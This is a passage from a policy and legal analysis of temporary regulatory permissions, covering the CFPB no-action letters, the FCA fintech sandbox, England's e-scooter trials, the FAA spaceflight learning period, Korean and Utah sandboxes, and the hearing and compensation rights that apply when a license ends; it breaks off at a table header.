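When California suspended Cruise's permits, the company's driverless cars could not legally use the state's roads. Upstart and Payactiv, by contrast, had never needed permission from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to operate. Other companies had lending models like Upstart's without a no-action letter. Payactiv was the only paycheck-advance company the CFPB approved, yet American workers drew $22.8 billion in wages early through their employers in 2022, according to the CFPB's *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z); Non-application to Earned Wage Access Products* (2025).

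Such a company, if it cares only about money, will keep its exemption only while the expected penalty it avoids is greater than the cost of complying with the conditions. For example, if it would face a 5% chance of a $20 million penalty without the exemption, the exemption is worth $1 million. If waiting for the regulator to review a new model would cost the company $3 million in lost business, it will give up the exemption.

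C is highest when the company wants to change its product quickly, which is also when the regulator most needs to look at it. The company is therefore likely to leave the program, and end its exemption, just before the riskiest period. The regulator can make leaving less attractive by reviewing changes faster or by enforcing the underlying law more often against companies outside the program. Threatening to end the exemption won't work, because the company has already decided it can manage without one.

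After the two companies left, the Bureau could still have investigated Upstart's new model or Payactiv's new fees, as it could those of any other company. But it no longer received advance notice of changes, and it would have had to prove a violation before it could stop anything. Payactiv also kept its protection for past conduct, because the Truth in Lending Act protects what a company did in good faith under an approval even after the agency has rescinded it.

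A termination clause therefore protects the public only if the activity is illegal without the license or the authority has a separate power to prohibit it. The first condition holds for unauthorized start-ups under the FCA, and the Emirati central bank has written a power to prohibit the activity into its sandbox rules.

### The Bureau's policy since 2022

The Bureau let both of its exemption policies expire on September 30, 2022. According to ICBA (2022), a community bank trade association that had supported the policies, the Bureau judged that they had not encouraged innovation that benefits consumers and that they fell short on transparency and public participation.

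On January 10, 2025, the Bureau issued new versions with conditions that responded directly to the two cases. An approval would end automatically if the company materially changed the product without permission. Companies could not advertise their approvals. The Bureau would not approve only one company on a topic and would invite its competitors to apply too. These conditions would have made it harder for a company to cite an old approval in support of a new product and would have reduced the commercial advantage of being first. They would not have kept Upstart or Payactiv under review, because both could change their products outside the program.

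The Bureau withdrew the new policies before anyone had much time to test them. On May 12, 2025, under an acting director appointed by the Trump administration, it withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the counts in the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) lists both January policies among them. In December 2025, the Bureau wrote that it expected to reissue its sandbox policy soon and cited the 2019 version, under which Payactiv had obtained its approval.

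The Bureau has since changed its reading of the laws behind both exemptions. In its December 2025 opinion, it concluded that earned wage access is not credit if the service meets four conditions. The amount advanced must not exceed wages already earned, the provider must recover it through payroll, it must have no claim on the worker if the paycheck falls short, and it must not assess the worker's credit risk. The Bureau dropped the requirement that the service be free, so a $1 daily fee would no longer disqualify a product. In April 2026 it issued a rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. If courts accept that reading, Upstart no longer faces most of the federal risk that its no-action letter covered, although intentional discrimination remains illegal and state laws may be stricter.

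### What the outcome figures measure

The FCA reviewed its sandbox after the first year, using its own records and the firms' final reports. It had received 146 applications and accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of those firms had tested a product or were still testing one. The other nine never started, some because they could not find the partners they needed. Banks had also refused accounts to several sandbox firms. In the first group, 75% of the accepted firms completed their tests, and about 90% of those, or roughly two-thirds of the group, were preparing a wider launch. Most of the firms with restricted authorization later obtained full authorization.

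Only one firm used its exit plan, and it did so because too few customers signed up. The review doesn't give the number of tests that stopped because they harmed customers. The FCA reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards, but a firm can follow the safeguards and still sell a product that harms people.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* used British fundraising data and found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that did not enter, and were 50% more likely to raise any. It attributes this partly to better information for investors and partly to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty.

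Such comparisons are vulnerable to selection bias, because the regulator picks the firms it expects to do well. The FCA accepts only products that it considers innovative, beneficial to consumers and ready to test. For example, half of its 146 applicants might have been strong firms with a 90% chance of success, and half weak firms with a 30% chance. If the FCA gave 45 of its 50 places to strong firms, on average 84% of the accepted firms would succeed, compared with 48% of the rejected ones, even if the sandbox had no effect.

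*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* partly addresses this problem by comparing firms that entered early with firms that entered later. The later entrants also passed the FCA's screening, so selection alone is less likely to explain the early firms' lead in fundraising. The funding result is therefore fairly credible, but it measures investors' confidence, which may have risen because the FCA had accepted the firm. The Bureau worried that Upstart's letter would have the same effect.

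If the FCA turns away the products most likely to hurt people, a low rate of harm in its tests is weak evidence of how those products would have performed, or of how a sandbox with looser admission would perform. The tests are also too small to rule out rare harms, and six months is too short to show whether a pension product serves its customers badly.

Interviews with firms help explain why so few tests end in a visible failure. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a chapter of Lauren Fahy's doctoral dissertation, draws on 32 questionnaires and on interviews with 21 small and medium-sized financial technology firms, 15 of which had taken part in the FCA's sandbox. More than half of the interviewed firms said they wanted to find out whether they could offer the product legally, more than whether the technology worked. Firms and officials mostly resolved that question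 before the test began, during the application, authorization and planning. Several firms simplified their products at that stage after learning which rules the original design would trigger. A doubtful product is therefore more likely to be changed or dropped before any customer uses it than to have its test terminated early.

That is good for customers, but it leaves little public evidence. Fahy found that a firm that fails at any stage has no duty to explain publicly what went wrong, so only the firm and the FCA learn from the failure. Competitors may repeat the mistake, and foreign regulators that copied the British sandbox can't see which products it screened out. Fahy also warns that the tests are not scientific experiments and may not show how a product would perform in the wider market, although the FCA has cited them in its policy papers. The study itself is limited because it relies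 on what firms chose to say and includes no customers or large companies.

The safeguards also make it harder to judge a firm's request to have its restrictions lifted. In most of the early tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser checked the software's recommendations, and in one test customers had to wait for the adviser's confirmation before acting. A test like this can finish without harming anyone even if the software often gives bad advice, just as a safety driver can keep a poor driverless car out of accidents. Before the FCA lets such a firm operate without the adviser, it needs to know how often the adviser corrected the software and how serious the errors were.

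## Why are temporary permissions extended or made permanent?

In July 2020, the British government legalized rental e-scooters in England for a planned 16-month trial. Ministers have since extended the trial five times, to May 2028, and Parliament has not yet passed a law that settles whether e-scooters should be allowed on the road.

A temporary permission can become lasting in three ways. Regulators can extend it repeatedly, so a technology can stay in use for years without anyone deciding whether it is safe enough to keep. The permission can also run until lawmakers have rewritten the ordinary rule, an approach South Korea has used. Or regulators can make it permanent after an evaluation, as when the FDA grants ordinary approval to a drug whose confirmatory trial succeeded.

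### England's e-scooters

The Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025) gives an official reason for each extension.

| New end date | Reason |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The pandemic had slowed the start of the trials |
| November 2022 | The department had issued new safety guidance in February 2022 |
| May 31, 2024 | The department wanted to reflect on what further evidence it might need |
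| May 2026 | It wanted to learn more about usage, safety and the environment, and about travel after the pandemic |
| May 2028 | It wanted to fill gaps in the evidence on safety, local conditions and the government's wider goals |

The first extension is easy to defend, because a trial that starts late also produces its evidence late. The extension to 2024 is harder to defend. The trials had been running for two years, and the department was still working out what it needed to know. Under the theory of experimental legislation, it should have settled that before the trials began. A minister confirmed the extension in July 2022, according to Move Electric's *Rental e-scooter trials to be extended until May 2024* (2022). The first national evaluation appeared five months later, too late to influence the decision. The department has since extended the trials twice more, and it expected a second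 evaluation to finish in 2026.

Meanwhile, people have come to use the services. In the West of England, the region around Bristol and Bath, they have made more than 16 million trips on rental e-scooters and e-bikes since 2020. The region is about to seek bids to continue and expand the scheme beyond 2027 (Wyatt, 2026, *e-scooter expansion*). London has started a third phase of its trial, in which Voi and Lime will operate until May 2028 (Musa, 2026, *London’s e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending*).

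Riding a private e-scooter on a public road is still illegal, so if the trials lapsed, England would lose all its legal e-scooters on the same day. A permanent law would probably force ministers to decide about private scooters too. Extending the trials preserves the service and avoids an argument over private scooters, which may explain why ministers keep doing it.

Few of the people affected seem happy with the extensions. The road safety charity IAM RoadSmart accused the government of "kicking the can down the road," according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Electric scooter trials extended until 2028*. In *Why Britain’s e-scooter limbo is costing lives and money*, Brown (2026), who heads an association of motor accident lawyers, blames six years of official dithering. Operators don't know whether they will have a business after the next end date, according to Thorpe (2025) in *England extends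 e-scooter trials but operators face continued uncertainty*.

An extension lets a local authority continue its trial but doesn't require it to. The number of trials fell from 30 in July 2022 to 18 by the time of the fifth extension. The department also kept the power to revoke the orders that allow particular scooters on the road, for example if an operator breaks its agreement with a local authority. The national permission can therefore continue while individual trials end or lose an operator.

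### The spaceflight learning period

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches to protect the public. In 2004 Congress barred it from proposing most rules for the safety of the people on board, so that companies could develop their spacecraft first. During this "learning period," a company must tell its passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle. The learning period temporarily exempts a whole industry from such regulation, though it isn't a license.

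The ban was originally to last eight years. Congress has moved the end date at least seven times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025).

| Year of the law | End of the learning period |
|---|---|
| 2004 | October 1, 2012 |
| 2012 | October 1, 2015 |
| 2015 | October 1, 2023 |
| 2023 | January 1, 2024 |
| 2023 | March 9, 2024 |
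| 2024 | May 11, 2024 |
| 2024 | January 1, 2025 |
| 2024 | January 1, 2028 |

Congress attached several of the later extensions to stopgap spending and aviation laws, so they lasted only months. It put the latest one in a defense bill. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* page lists January 1, 2028, as the current end date.

If Congress does nothing before that date, companies can keep flying and the FAA can start proposing rules. Before the latest extension, the agency expected to complete a rule about five years after April 2023, when it set up an advisory group. Expiry would therefore have much milder consequences than it does for the e-scooters, but Congress has extended the deadline every time.

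Congress already had an independent evaluation when it granted the latest extension, so a late evaluation can't explain it. Congress had ordered the evaluation in 2015 to find out whether the industry and the government were ready for safety rules. RAND delivered it in April 2023 and recommended letting the learning period, the ban on such rules, expire. The FAA agreed. One of the industry's arguments for keeping the ban was that it helped companies develop voluntary safety standards, but RAND did not find that it had. Congress extended the ban to 2028 anyway and asked for no further reports.

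The commercial operators on the FAA's advisory committee include every American company that flies people to space, and they unanimously supported the learning period. They feared early rules would freeze designs that companies were still improving. That worry is reasonable in an industry with three operators and very different vehicles. But the committee also said the industry would be ready for regulation only when flights were routine, which "could take decades."

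A decision to regulate commercial human spaceflight has to rest mainly on engineering judgment, because another three years of flights will not provide enough data to show how safe the spacecraft are. By May 2025, American companies had flown 36 suborbital missions with people on board, and one had ended in a fatal accident. That record is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 12%. NASA requires the spacecraft that carry its own astronauts to have an estimated risk of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270. By the rule of three, demonstrating that level of safety would take about 810 flights without a loss. American companies flew 12 missions with people aboard in 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and at that pace 810 flights would take more than 67 years.

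Under the law's one exit condition tied to harm, the FAA may regulate a design feature or operating practice that has seriously injured or killed someone on board, or has contributed to an event that posed a high risk of serious injury or death. Only one accident has met this condition, the 2014 breakup of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo during a test flight, which killed one crew member and injured another. The FAA issued no new rules afterward, and the accident investigators had not recommended any.

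A condition like this lets the agency respond to a danger only after it has hurt someone or nearly done so, when the pressure to act fast is greatest. A former head of the FAA's space office warned that "rushed regulations are bad regulations" in Axios' *Private human spaceflight regulation is up in the air* (2023), which is a good reason to start writing rules before an accident. Some in the industry want to wait much longer, and the Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* asks Congress for at least another eight years.

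### South Korea's open-ended permits

South Korea opened its first regulatory sandboxes in 2019. A company whose product the law did not allow could get an exemption for two years, renewable once for two more. The four-year limit was based on the assumption that lawmakers would change the law by then if the test went well. By 2021 the first exemptions were expiring, and the government worried that successful services would have to close because the law had not changed in time.

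It responded by removing the fixed end date for some of them. The industry ministry's sandbox changed first, in 2021, as reported by Kwon, in *'Regulatory Sandbox' Temporary Approval Introduced... Preventing Business Suspension Even After Expiration*. The new procedure works as follows:

1. The company asks the government to revise the law that stands in the way of its product.
2. The exemption stays in force while officials decide whether a revision is necessary.
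3. If they start revising the law and the company has shown that its product is safe, the exemption becomes a temporary permit.
4. The permit lasts until the revision is complete.

The National Assembly approved a similar change for the information technology sandbox in 2022. According to Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Enhances Effectiveness of ICT Regulatory Sandbox*, a government committee on regulatory reform settles any disagreement over whether the law should change. A company can't get the longer permit if another law explicitly prohibits its activity.

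The Financial Services Commission (FSC) can extend a financial sandbox exemption by up to 18 months once the authorities have decided to change the rules, according to the FSC's *Government Approves Revised Law to Support Innovative Financial Services* (2021). A financial firm can therefore still lose its permission if the rules have not changed by the time the extension ends.

Lim's *Extension of Regulatory Exemptions for Mobile Electronic Notifications* describes the first two extensions of this kind in the information technology sandbox, which the science ministry granted in 2023. One went to a service that sends official notices, such as tax and pension letters, to people's phones. By the end of 2022, 403 public institutions had used it to send 300 million notices. The other went to a website where car owners compare offers from scrap dealers, which had handled 1,416 transactions in almost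 four years.

The notice service and the scrap website got the same extension because in each case the responsible agency had decided that the law should change. Ending the notice service would have disrupted hundreds of public offices, but few people would have missed the scrap website. A service can therefore stay open without many users, though their number may influence the agency's decision.

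The Korean rule solves a real problem, since a company that has shown its product to be safe shouldn't have to close because the legislature is slow. But it also removes a deadline that put pressure on the government, because officials who delayed a revision would have had to explain why a popular service was closing. Now the service stays open while they delay, and a permit holder with few competitors may even prefer the temporary arrangement. A permit that lasts until a revision is complete also needs a rule for what happens if lawmakers abandon the revision, because otherwise it could last indefinitely.

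Some Korean permits have led to permanent changes in the law. DigitalToday reports that the government revised the relevant rules after a temporary permit allowed the supply of explosives for private space rockets. That permit came from a separate sandbox for research and development zones, which has exempted 37 technologies since 2021. The National Assembly has since amended the law behind that sandbox to clarify that people hurt by an exempted project can claim compensation. That protection matters more if exemptions last longer, because more people will be exposed to the projects.

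### Utah's legal-services sandbox

The Utah Supreme Court launched a sandbox for legal services in August 2020. It lets companies offer services that the ordinary rules forbid, for example because the company has nonlawyer owners or a nonlawyer gives the advice. According to Law360, the court approved the program for two years, after which it could end the program or let it continue. In May 2021, the court extended the term to seven years. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) explains that the court wanted more time for the effects to appear and for researchers to assess them.

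As of January 2024, the sandbox had 51 authorized entities, and participants had provided 76,216 services. The office that runs it had received 14 complaints. Nine of them alleged one of three harms that the court tracks: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to exercise legal rights, or the purchase of an unnecessary service. That is one complaint for every 5,444 services and one allegation of harm for every 8,468. (Cornett and colleagues give the overall complaint rate as one in 4,011, which would fit 19 complaints, not 14.)

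These low numbers are weaker evidence about the new kinds of service than they seem. Lawyers, their employees or document software with a lawyer's involvement provided about four-fifths of the services, so only about 14,000 came from nonlawyer providers. The one entity that the court had placed in the most innovative category withdrew without serving anyone. The office had carried out only three quality audits, which found no substantial harm. Nobody tracks complaints about ordinary legal services in a comparable way, so there is no baseline. The evaluators also have a stake in the outcome, because they work for or with IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that published the model on which Utah largely based its sandbox.

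The court has ended some permissions for reasons unrelated to harm. In September 2024 it required every participant to serve Utah residents who lack access to legal help, and those that didn't had to withdraw or lose their authorization. The court said some of the less innovative entities had taken up too much of the office's time. When an entity leaves, the office removes its authorization documents from the website and posts only a record of the departure, so outsiders can learn little from the exits, as with the British financial sandbox.

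The sandbox is in its second phase and is authorized until August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*. In 2025 the court set up a committee to recommend what should follow the sandbox. The committee planned to deliver its final report in the summer or fall of 2026, which would leave the court about a year to write permanent rules. Britain has had no such schedule for its e-scooters.

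According to the committee's interim report, published by the Utah Supreme Court (2026), a group studying the ban on nonlawyer ownership of law firms found that no business with nonlawyer owners had yet measurably affected access to justice. It also found that some companies from outside Utah had used the sandbox mainly to market themselves. The group was nevertheless considering a permanent rule that would let nonlawyers own up to 49% of a firm. Firms would register and report to the authorities, without the extensive vetting that the sandbox requires.

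The change could be made permanent even though the trial has shown no benefit, partly because the court didn't set out to measure the benefit. Its appellate administrator told IAALS that the court collected data to regulate the participants, not to study access to justice. The new rule could still be worth keeping if it does little harm and costs little to run. But the evidence of little harm comes from a program that vetted its participants, and the group would drop most of that vetting.

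The planned conversion also applies to rules, not individual licenses. Committee members noted that a couple of current participants don't fit any of the four topics under study, so those businesses might have no legal basis after August 2027 even if the reform succeeds. Some participants told the evaluators that uncertainty about permanent licenses had made companies hesitate to join.

### Why ending a trial gets harder

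The threshold for stopping a trial, B/(B + H), depends only on the ratio of the benefit at stake (B) to the harm (H). When twice as many people use the service, both B and H roughly double, so the threshold stays about the same. Growth alone therefore doesn't justify demanding stronger evidence before stopping.

Dependence is different because people lose more if the service stops after they have adapted to it. Commuters may have sold their cars, cities may have built parking bays and companies may have bought new fleets. If H was nine times B and the extra loss equals the original B, the lost benefit doubles while H stays the same, and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%.

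The authority should count that extra loss, but it also helps create the loss each time it extends the trial. After several extensions, the authority may be right to continue a service that it would have been right to stop at the first expiry date, even if it has learned nothing new about the danger.

Political pressure also favors extensions, because people who depend on a service notice when it closes, while those it might injure next year don't know they will be hurt. Officials rarely have to choose between ending a trial and approving the technology permanently, because they can usually grant a short extension, which postpones the blame for either decision. Each two-year extension of the e-scooter trial looked small, but together they have made the trial almost six times as long as planned.

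### What studies of sunset clauses have found

Scholars have written far more theory than empirical research on temporary laws. Bar‐Siman‐Tov (2018), in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, pointed out this gap and combined several methods to study how these laws work in practice. Most of the other evidence comes from the United States and covers the passage of temporary laws better than their expiry.

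Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested the common belief that a sunset clause makes a law more acceptable to its opponents. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read one of 18 versions of a proposed law. The versions differed in topic (drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid), political slant (liberal, conservative or neutral) and sunset clause (none, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation).

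In a survey experiment from the fall of 2019, sunset clauses did not increase support for laws overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The paper suggests several explanations, including that liberals care more about evidence or cared more about these two topics, but the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between them. Republicans held the White House at the time, and the pattern might differ under another government.

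Underhill and Ayres also describe a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Bills with a time limit became law 13% of the time, compared with 5% for permanent ones. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset clause to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60%. This finding and the survey results may both be right, because legislators bargain with each other in ways that survey respondents don't. The bills that get time limits may also be easier to pass for other reasons.

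Research on what happens at the end date mostly concerns government agencies. From 1976 on, many American states passed sunset laws under which an agency would close unless the legislature renewed it after a review. A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney found that 12 states had dropped these reviews. The reviews had taken a lot of time and money, interest groups had lobbied hard to protect the agencies, and fewer agencies had closed than supporters of the reviews had hoped.

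Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt reached a more favorable conclusion about sunset laws in 2025, using roughly 60 years of data on the states. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adopting a sunset law was associated with a rise in economic output per person of 27%, or about $9,000, within ten years. Most of the gains came in the first five years, possibly because the first reviews eliminated the worst programs and agencies then learned how to pass later reviews. Quandt recommends that legislatures vote on every renewal and avoid automatic extensions.

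The 27% estimate is too large to take at face value. Closing some agencies and trimming others could hardly raise a state's output by a quarter. Some states showed no gain or a loss, and the average became meaningfully smaller when Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good match. Good matches are hard to find because 36 states adopted sunset reviews between 1976 and 1982, leaving few for comparison. The idea that a deadline works only if people believe in it is more plausible than the estimate, and it fits the spaceflight case, where companies have good reason to expect another extension.

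### How far the findings apply to licenses

The findings on why temporary laws pass probably also apply to licenses. An official who doubts a new technology can approve a two-year permit more easily than a permanent one, and the company can hope that a trial without incidents will persuade the doubters. Underhill and Ayres add that people who benefit from a temporary law, or come to rely on it, are likely to campaign to renew it. A license holder has an even stronger motive, because its whole business may depend on the renewal.

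The findings on expiry are harder to apply to experimental licenses, because inaction by lawmakers can end a temporary law but prolong a license. A law with a sunset clause ends unless a majority of legislators vote to keep it, so a divided legislature tends to let it expire. The British transport department, however, can extend the e-scooter trials through its own regulations, and in Korea a permit now continues if the legislature fails to act.

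Sunset reviews assess whether a state agency is worth its cost, and the agency's work is usually familiar, but a licensing authority often has to judge a dangerous product whose risk only the company fully understands. Sunset reviews are most useful here as a warning about how much work reviews take. If renewal requires a thorough review, someone has to pay for it, and Utah's committee listed the staff and money needed to run the sandbox among its main lessons.

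### The case for extending a trial

Some trials are extended because the original term was too short to show whether the technology was hazardous. Utah's legal services sandbox originally had a two-year term ending in August 2022. By that July, nonlawyer providers had delivered 2,876 services. If they had been seriously harming one client in 5,000, there would have been only a 44% chance that even one case had occurred by then. By January 2024, they had delivered 13,932 services and the chance had risen to 94%, though someone would still have had to notice the harm and report it.

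Utah's court also extended the term early, before it had results to defend or many clients who depended on the services, which makes it more plausible that the court was correcting a design mistake. When an authority extends a trial in its last months, it is harder to tell whether it wants more evidence or is avoiding a decision.

Pausing a trial can also be worse than continuing it, because users may switch to something more dangerous in the meantime. If the e-scooter trials had lapsed in 2026, some riders might have bought private scooters, which are illegal on public roads and not covered by the trials' rules on insurance and vehicle standards.

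More time helps only if the authority uses it to learn something that could change its decision. Underhill and Ayres describe a conditional sunset clause, under which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it works. If the evaluation is favorable, the law can either continue automatically or still need a vote to renew it. In a license, the automatic version would protect a successful company from a slow legislature, as Korea's permits do, but would still close the service if the evidence were unfavorable or missing. The choice of evaluator would be very important, because the evaluator would in effect decide whether the license continued.

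When the British government last extended its e-scooter trials, it said what it still wanted to learn, and it will let more towns join only if they can provide insights that the existing trials can't. But its published reasons for the extension don't include a casualty rate, or any other result, that would lead it to end the trials in May 2028.

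## What is owed to the license holder and to users when permission ends?

If the British government ended its e-scooter trials before May 2028, operators would own thousands of scooters that they could not legally rent out, and some riders would have paid for passes they could no longer use. The operators might demand a hearing or compensation, and the riders might demand refunds. In the United States, a license holder usually has a right to a hearing, though often only after the authority has acted. Its claim to compensation is usually weak. Users have even less protection, apart from whatever the terms of the license give them.

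### Acting before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments to take a person's property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to be heard. If the public is in danger, the hearing can come afterward. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), city inspectors had demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a warehouse to destroy as unfit to eat. The company argued that there was plenty of time for a hearing because the poultry was sound and would keep for three months in cold storage.

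The Court ruled for the city. The Court reasoned that a hearing might take a long time, that somebody would have to guard the poultry until it ended, and that a legislature could reasonably decide not to wait. But the inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, who could sue for the loss afterward. The inspectors would then have the burden of proving to a jury that the food had been unfit. The city had also blocked the warehouse's entire business until the company gave up the poultry. The Court thought that indefensible, although the company had not asked for a ruling on it.

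The company's best objection was that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence. A suspension avoids this because both sides can still examine a grounded fleet. However, the right to sue offers less protection now than the Court assumed in 1908, because officials often have immunity and federal law bars most damages claims over an agency's discretionary judgments. A license holder today depends more on getting a hearing soon after the order.

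In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how soon a state must hold a hearing after suspending a license. John Barchi trained a harness horse that tested positive for a drug after a race in New York. The state suspended his license for 15 days, although two lie-detector tests supported his claim that he knew nothing about the drug. The Court held that the state could suspend a license before a hearing if it had probable cause, and that an expert's report of the test result was enough. But New York law set no date for the later hearing and gave the racing board another 30 days to decide, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court held that this violated due process because the hearing had to begin and end without appreciable delay.

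California requires a hearing within 21 days of a request after an immediate order, which seems to fit this principle. Barchi's problem can still arise if the authority suspends a fixed-term license near the end of its term. The holder might win the hearing only after the license has expired, unless the suspension also pauses the term.

### Weighing a hearing against the danger

Courts use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing written medical evidence, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court disagreed after weighing three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

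Courts don't assign these factors a monetary value, but an invented case shows how they interact. A company flies delivery drones under an experimental license, and two of them fall into streets in one week without hurting anyone. The agency's engineers blame a battery fault. One in five such findings is wrong. A hearing takes 20 days and always catches the mistake.

- **Private interest.** The company loses $100,000 for each day its drones are grounded, or $2 million in 20 days.
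- **Risk of a mistake.** A hearing held first would spare the company that loss in the one case in five where the engineers are wrong, which is worth $400,000 on average.
- **Government's interest.** A fleet with the fault has a one-in-ten chance of killing someone within 20 days. Letting the drones fly until the hearing ends therefore carries an 8% chance of a death. At $13 million per life, roughly the value that American transport officials use, the expected cost is about $1 million.

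The agency should ground the drones before holding a hearing. But if that hearing took more than 52 days, mistaken groundings would cost over $1 million on average, and letting the drones fly during a 20-day hearing would have been better. A prompt hearing therefore helps justify suspending first. If the agency could remove most of the danger by keeping the drones away from streets, the company would lose less and would have a weaker claim to a prior hearing.

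Eldridge depended on his benefits more than most companies depend on one trial. But he would have received back pay if he had won, while a company that wins its license back does not normally recover the lost business. The Court in *Mathews* also considered how long a wrongful loss might last, and it upheld the procedure even though a final decision after a hearing took more than a year.

The value of a live hearing depends on what the two sides disagree about. The Court trusted written medical reports in Eldridge's case, but it recognized that written evidence is a poor basis for judging whether someone is telling the truth. The case against Cruise raised both kinds of question. Vehicle data could settle how far the car had moved, but determining whether Cruise had shown officials the whole video depended partly on people's memories of a meeting.

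For a revocation, too, written submissions can be enough. In the D.C. Circuit's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), a Chinese state-owned carrier challenged the revocation of its American licenses. The commission had considered two rounds of written argument but refused a live hearing. The court found this sufficient because the company did not dispute the main facts. It also held that the agency need not wait for harm to occur before revoking a license. The Ninth Circuit's *China Unicom (Americas) Operations Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024) upheld a similar revocation, with one judge dissenting. Courts defer heavily to the government on national security, so an agency that revoked a license over a battery fault should expect closer scrutiny.

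### What federal agencies must do under section 558(c)

Federal agencies have an additional duty under section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend, revoke or otherwise withdraw a license, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action and give the holder a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements." The section does not bind state agencies such as the California DMV.

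This second chance suits a fault that the holder can correct. The drone company would get a letter, replace its batteries and keep its license. It is less useful when a product follows every rule but is still dangerous, because the holder has no violation to correct. China Telecom was in a similar position, since the FCC was mainly concerned about who owned it. The company seemed to concede that it could not comply in a way that would satisfy the agency, and the D.C. Circuit saw no point in giving it another chance.

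An agency may skip the warning if the holder acted willfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise." A company that deliberately hid accident data could therefore lose its second chance. The safety exception would probably cover most urgent hazards. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether that exception covered China Telecom, because the FCC had already given the company several chances to respond. Neither exception removes the constitutional right to a hearing, which applies whenever the license counts as property.

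Under section 558(c), a timely renewal application also keeps a federal license for "an activity of a continuing nature" in force until the agency decides. If the drone company's license ends on December 31 and the agency doesn't rule on its application until August, the company can keep flying until then without showing anything new about safety. The agency can still suspend the license during that time if it has grounds.

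The FCC appears to have written its experimental licenses to avoid this result. Under the rules in the eCFR's *Experimental Radio Service* (2013), an applicant accepts that the license confers no right to conduct "an activity of a continuing nature," the same phrase that triggers the renewal rule. For permits of up to six months, however, the FCC offers a weaker version of that rule. An operator that applies for a longer license at least 15 days before its permit ends may continue while the application is pending. This protects the operator from agency delay, but the FCC can end the protection by notifying the operator.

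### Compensation and legitimate expectations

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A license can be property that entitles its holder to a hearing, as Barchi's was, without being property the government has to pay for. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for the value that revocable federal grazing permits had added to a ranch it took. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court rejected a gun importer's claim for compensation after the government revoked its import permits. The holder of an experimental license would probably not be compensated either, because it knows from the start that the authority may withdraw permission.

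A contract gives a company a much better claim. In the 1980s, federal regulators promised investors favorable accounting treatment if they took over failing savings banks, and Congress later abolished that treatment. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. Few experimental licenses contain a comparable promise.

EU law protects a business's legitimate expectations only if the authority gave precise and unconditional assurances and a prudent business would not have expected the rule to change. In *Mulder* (1988), the EU's Court of Justice ruled for a Dutch farmer who had accepted public money to stop selling milk for five years, after which new production quotas shut him out of the market. In 1992 it held that farmers in this position were entitled to damages. In *Plantanol* (2009), a fuel company complained that Germany had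 ended a tax break years before the date set in the law. The Court held that even a published end date did not automatically rule out an earlier one, and it left the German court to decide whether a prudent company would have expected the change.

Stating expressly that permission is temporary therefore defeats most claims to renewal in both systems. But in the EU, an end date alone may encourage the holder to rely on the permission until then, so the license should also state that the authority can end it earlier if evidence of harm appears. The FCC's rules are unusually explicit that the applicant bears the loss. They let a company start building an experimental satellite before it has a license, but "entirely at the applicant's risk."

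In the United States, such statements can also affect the right to a hearing. The FCC may, at its discretion, cancel an experimental radio license at any time "without notice or hearing," although the holder can ask for review afterward. A holder whose license the agency can end for any reason probably has no property interest in it, so the Constitution would not require a hearing. Barchi had a property interest because New York could suspend him only if it showed that someone had drugged the horse and that he was at least negligent. An authority that limits itself to stated grounds can't avoid a hearing by adding a clause that denies one. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a case about public employees whom the law allowed to be fired only for cause.

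### What users can expect

Users generally have no right to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), residents of a nursing home argued that they had a right to a hearing before the government stopped paying for care there, which would force many of them to move. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the government was acting against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly.

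Their protection therefore has to come from the rules of the trial. Missouri's sandbox statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets a firm test a product for 24 months and apply for extensions, up to seven years in total. *Exit from a Sandbox and Next Steps* (Didenko, 2019), slides for an Asian Development Bank workshop, quotes the terms that Malaysia's central bank imposed at the time on a firm whose approval it revoked. The table compares those terms with the FCC's rules for market trials, in which companies lease unapproved radio devices to the public.

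| | Missouri, at exit | Malaysia, after revocation | FCC market trials |
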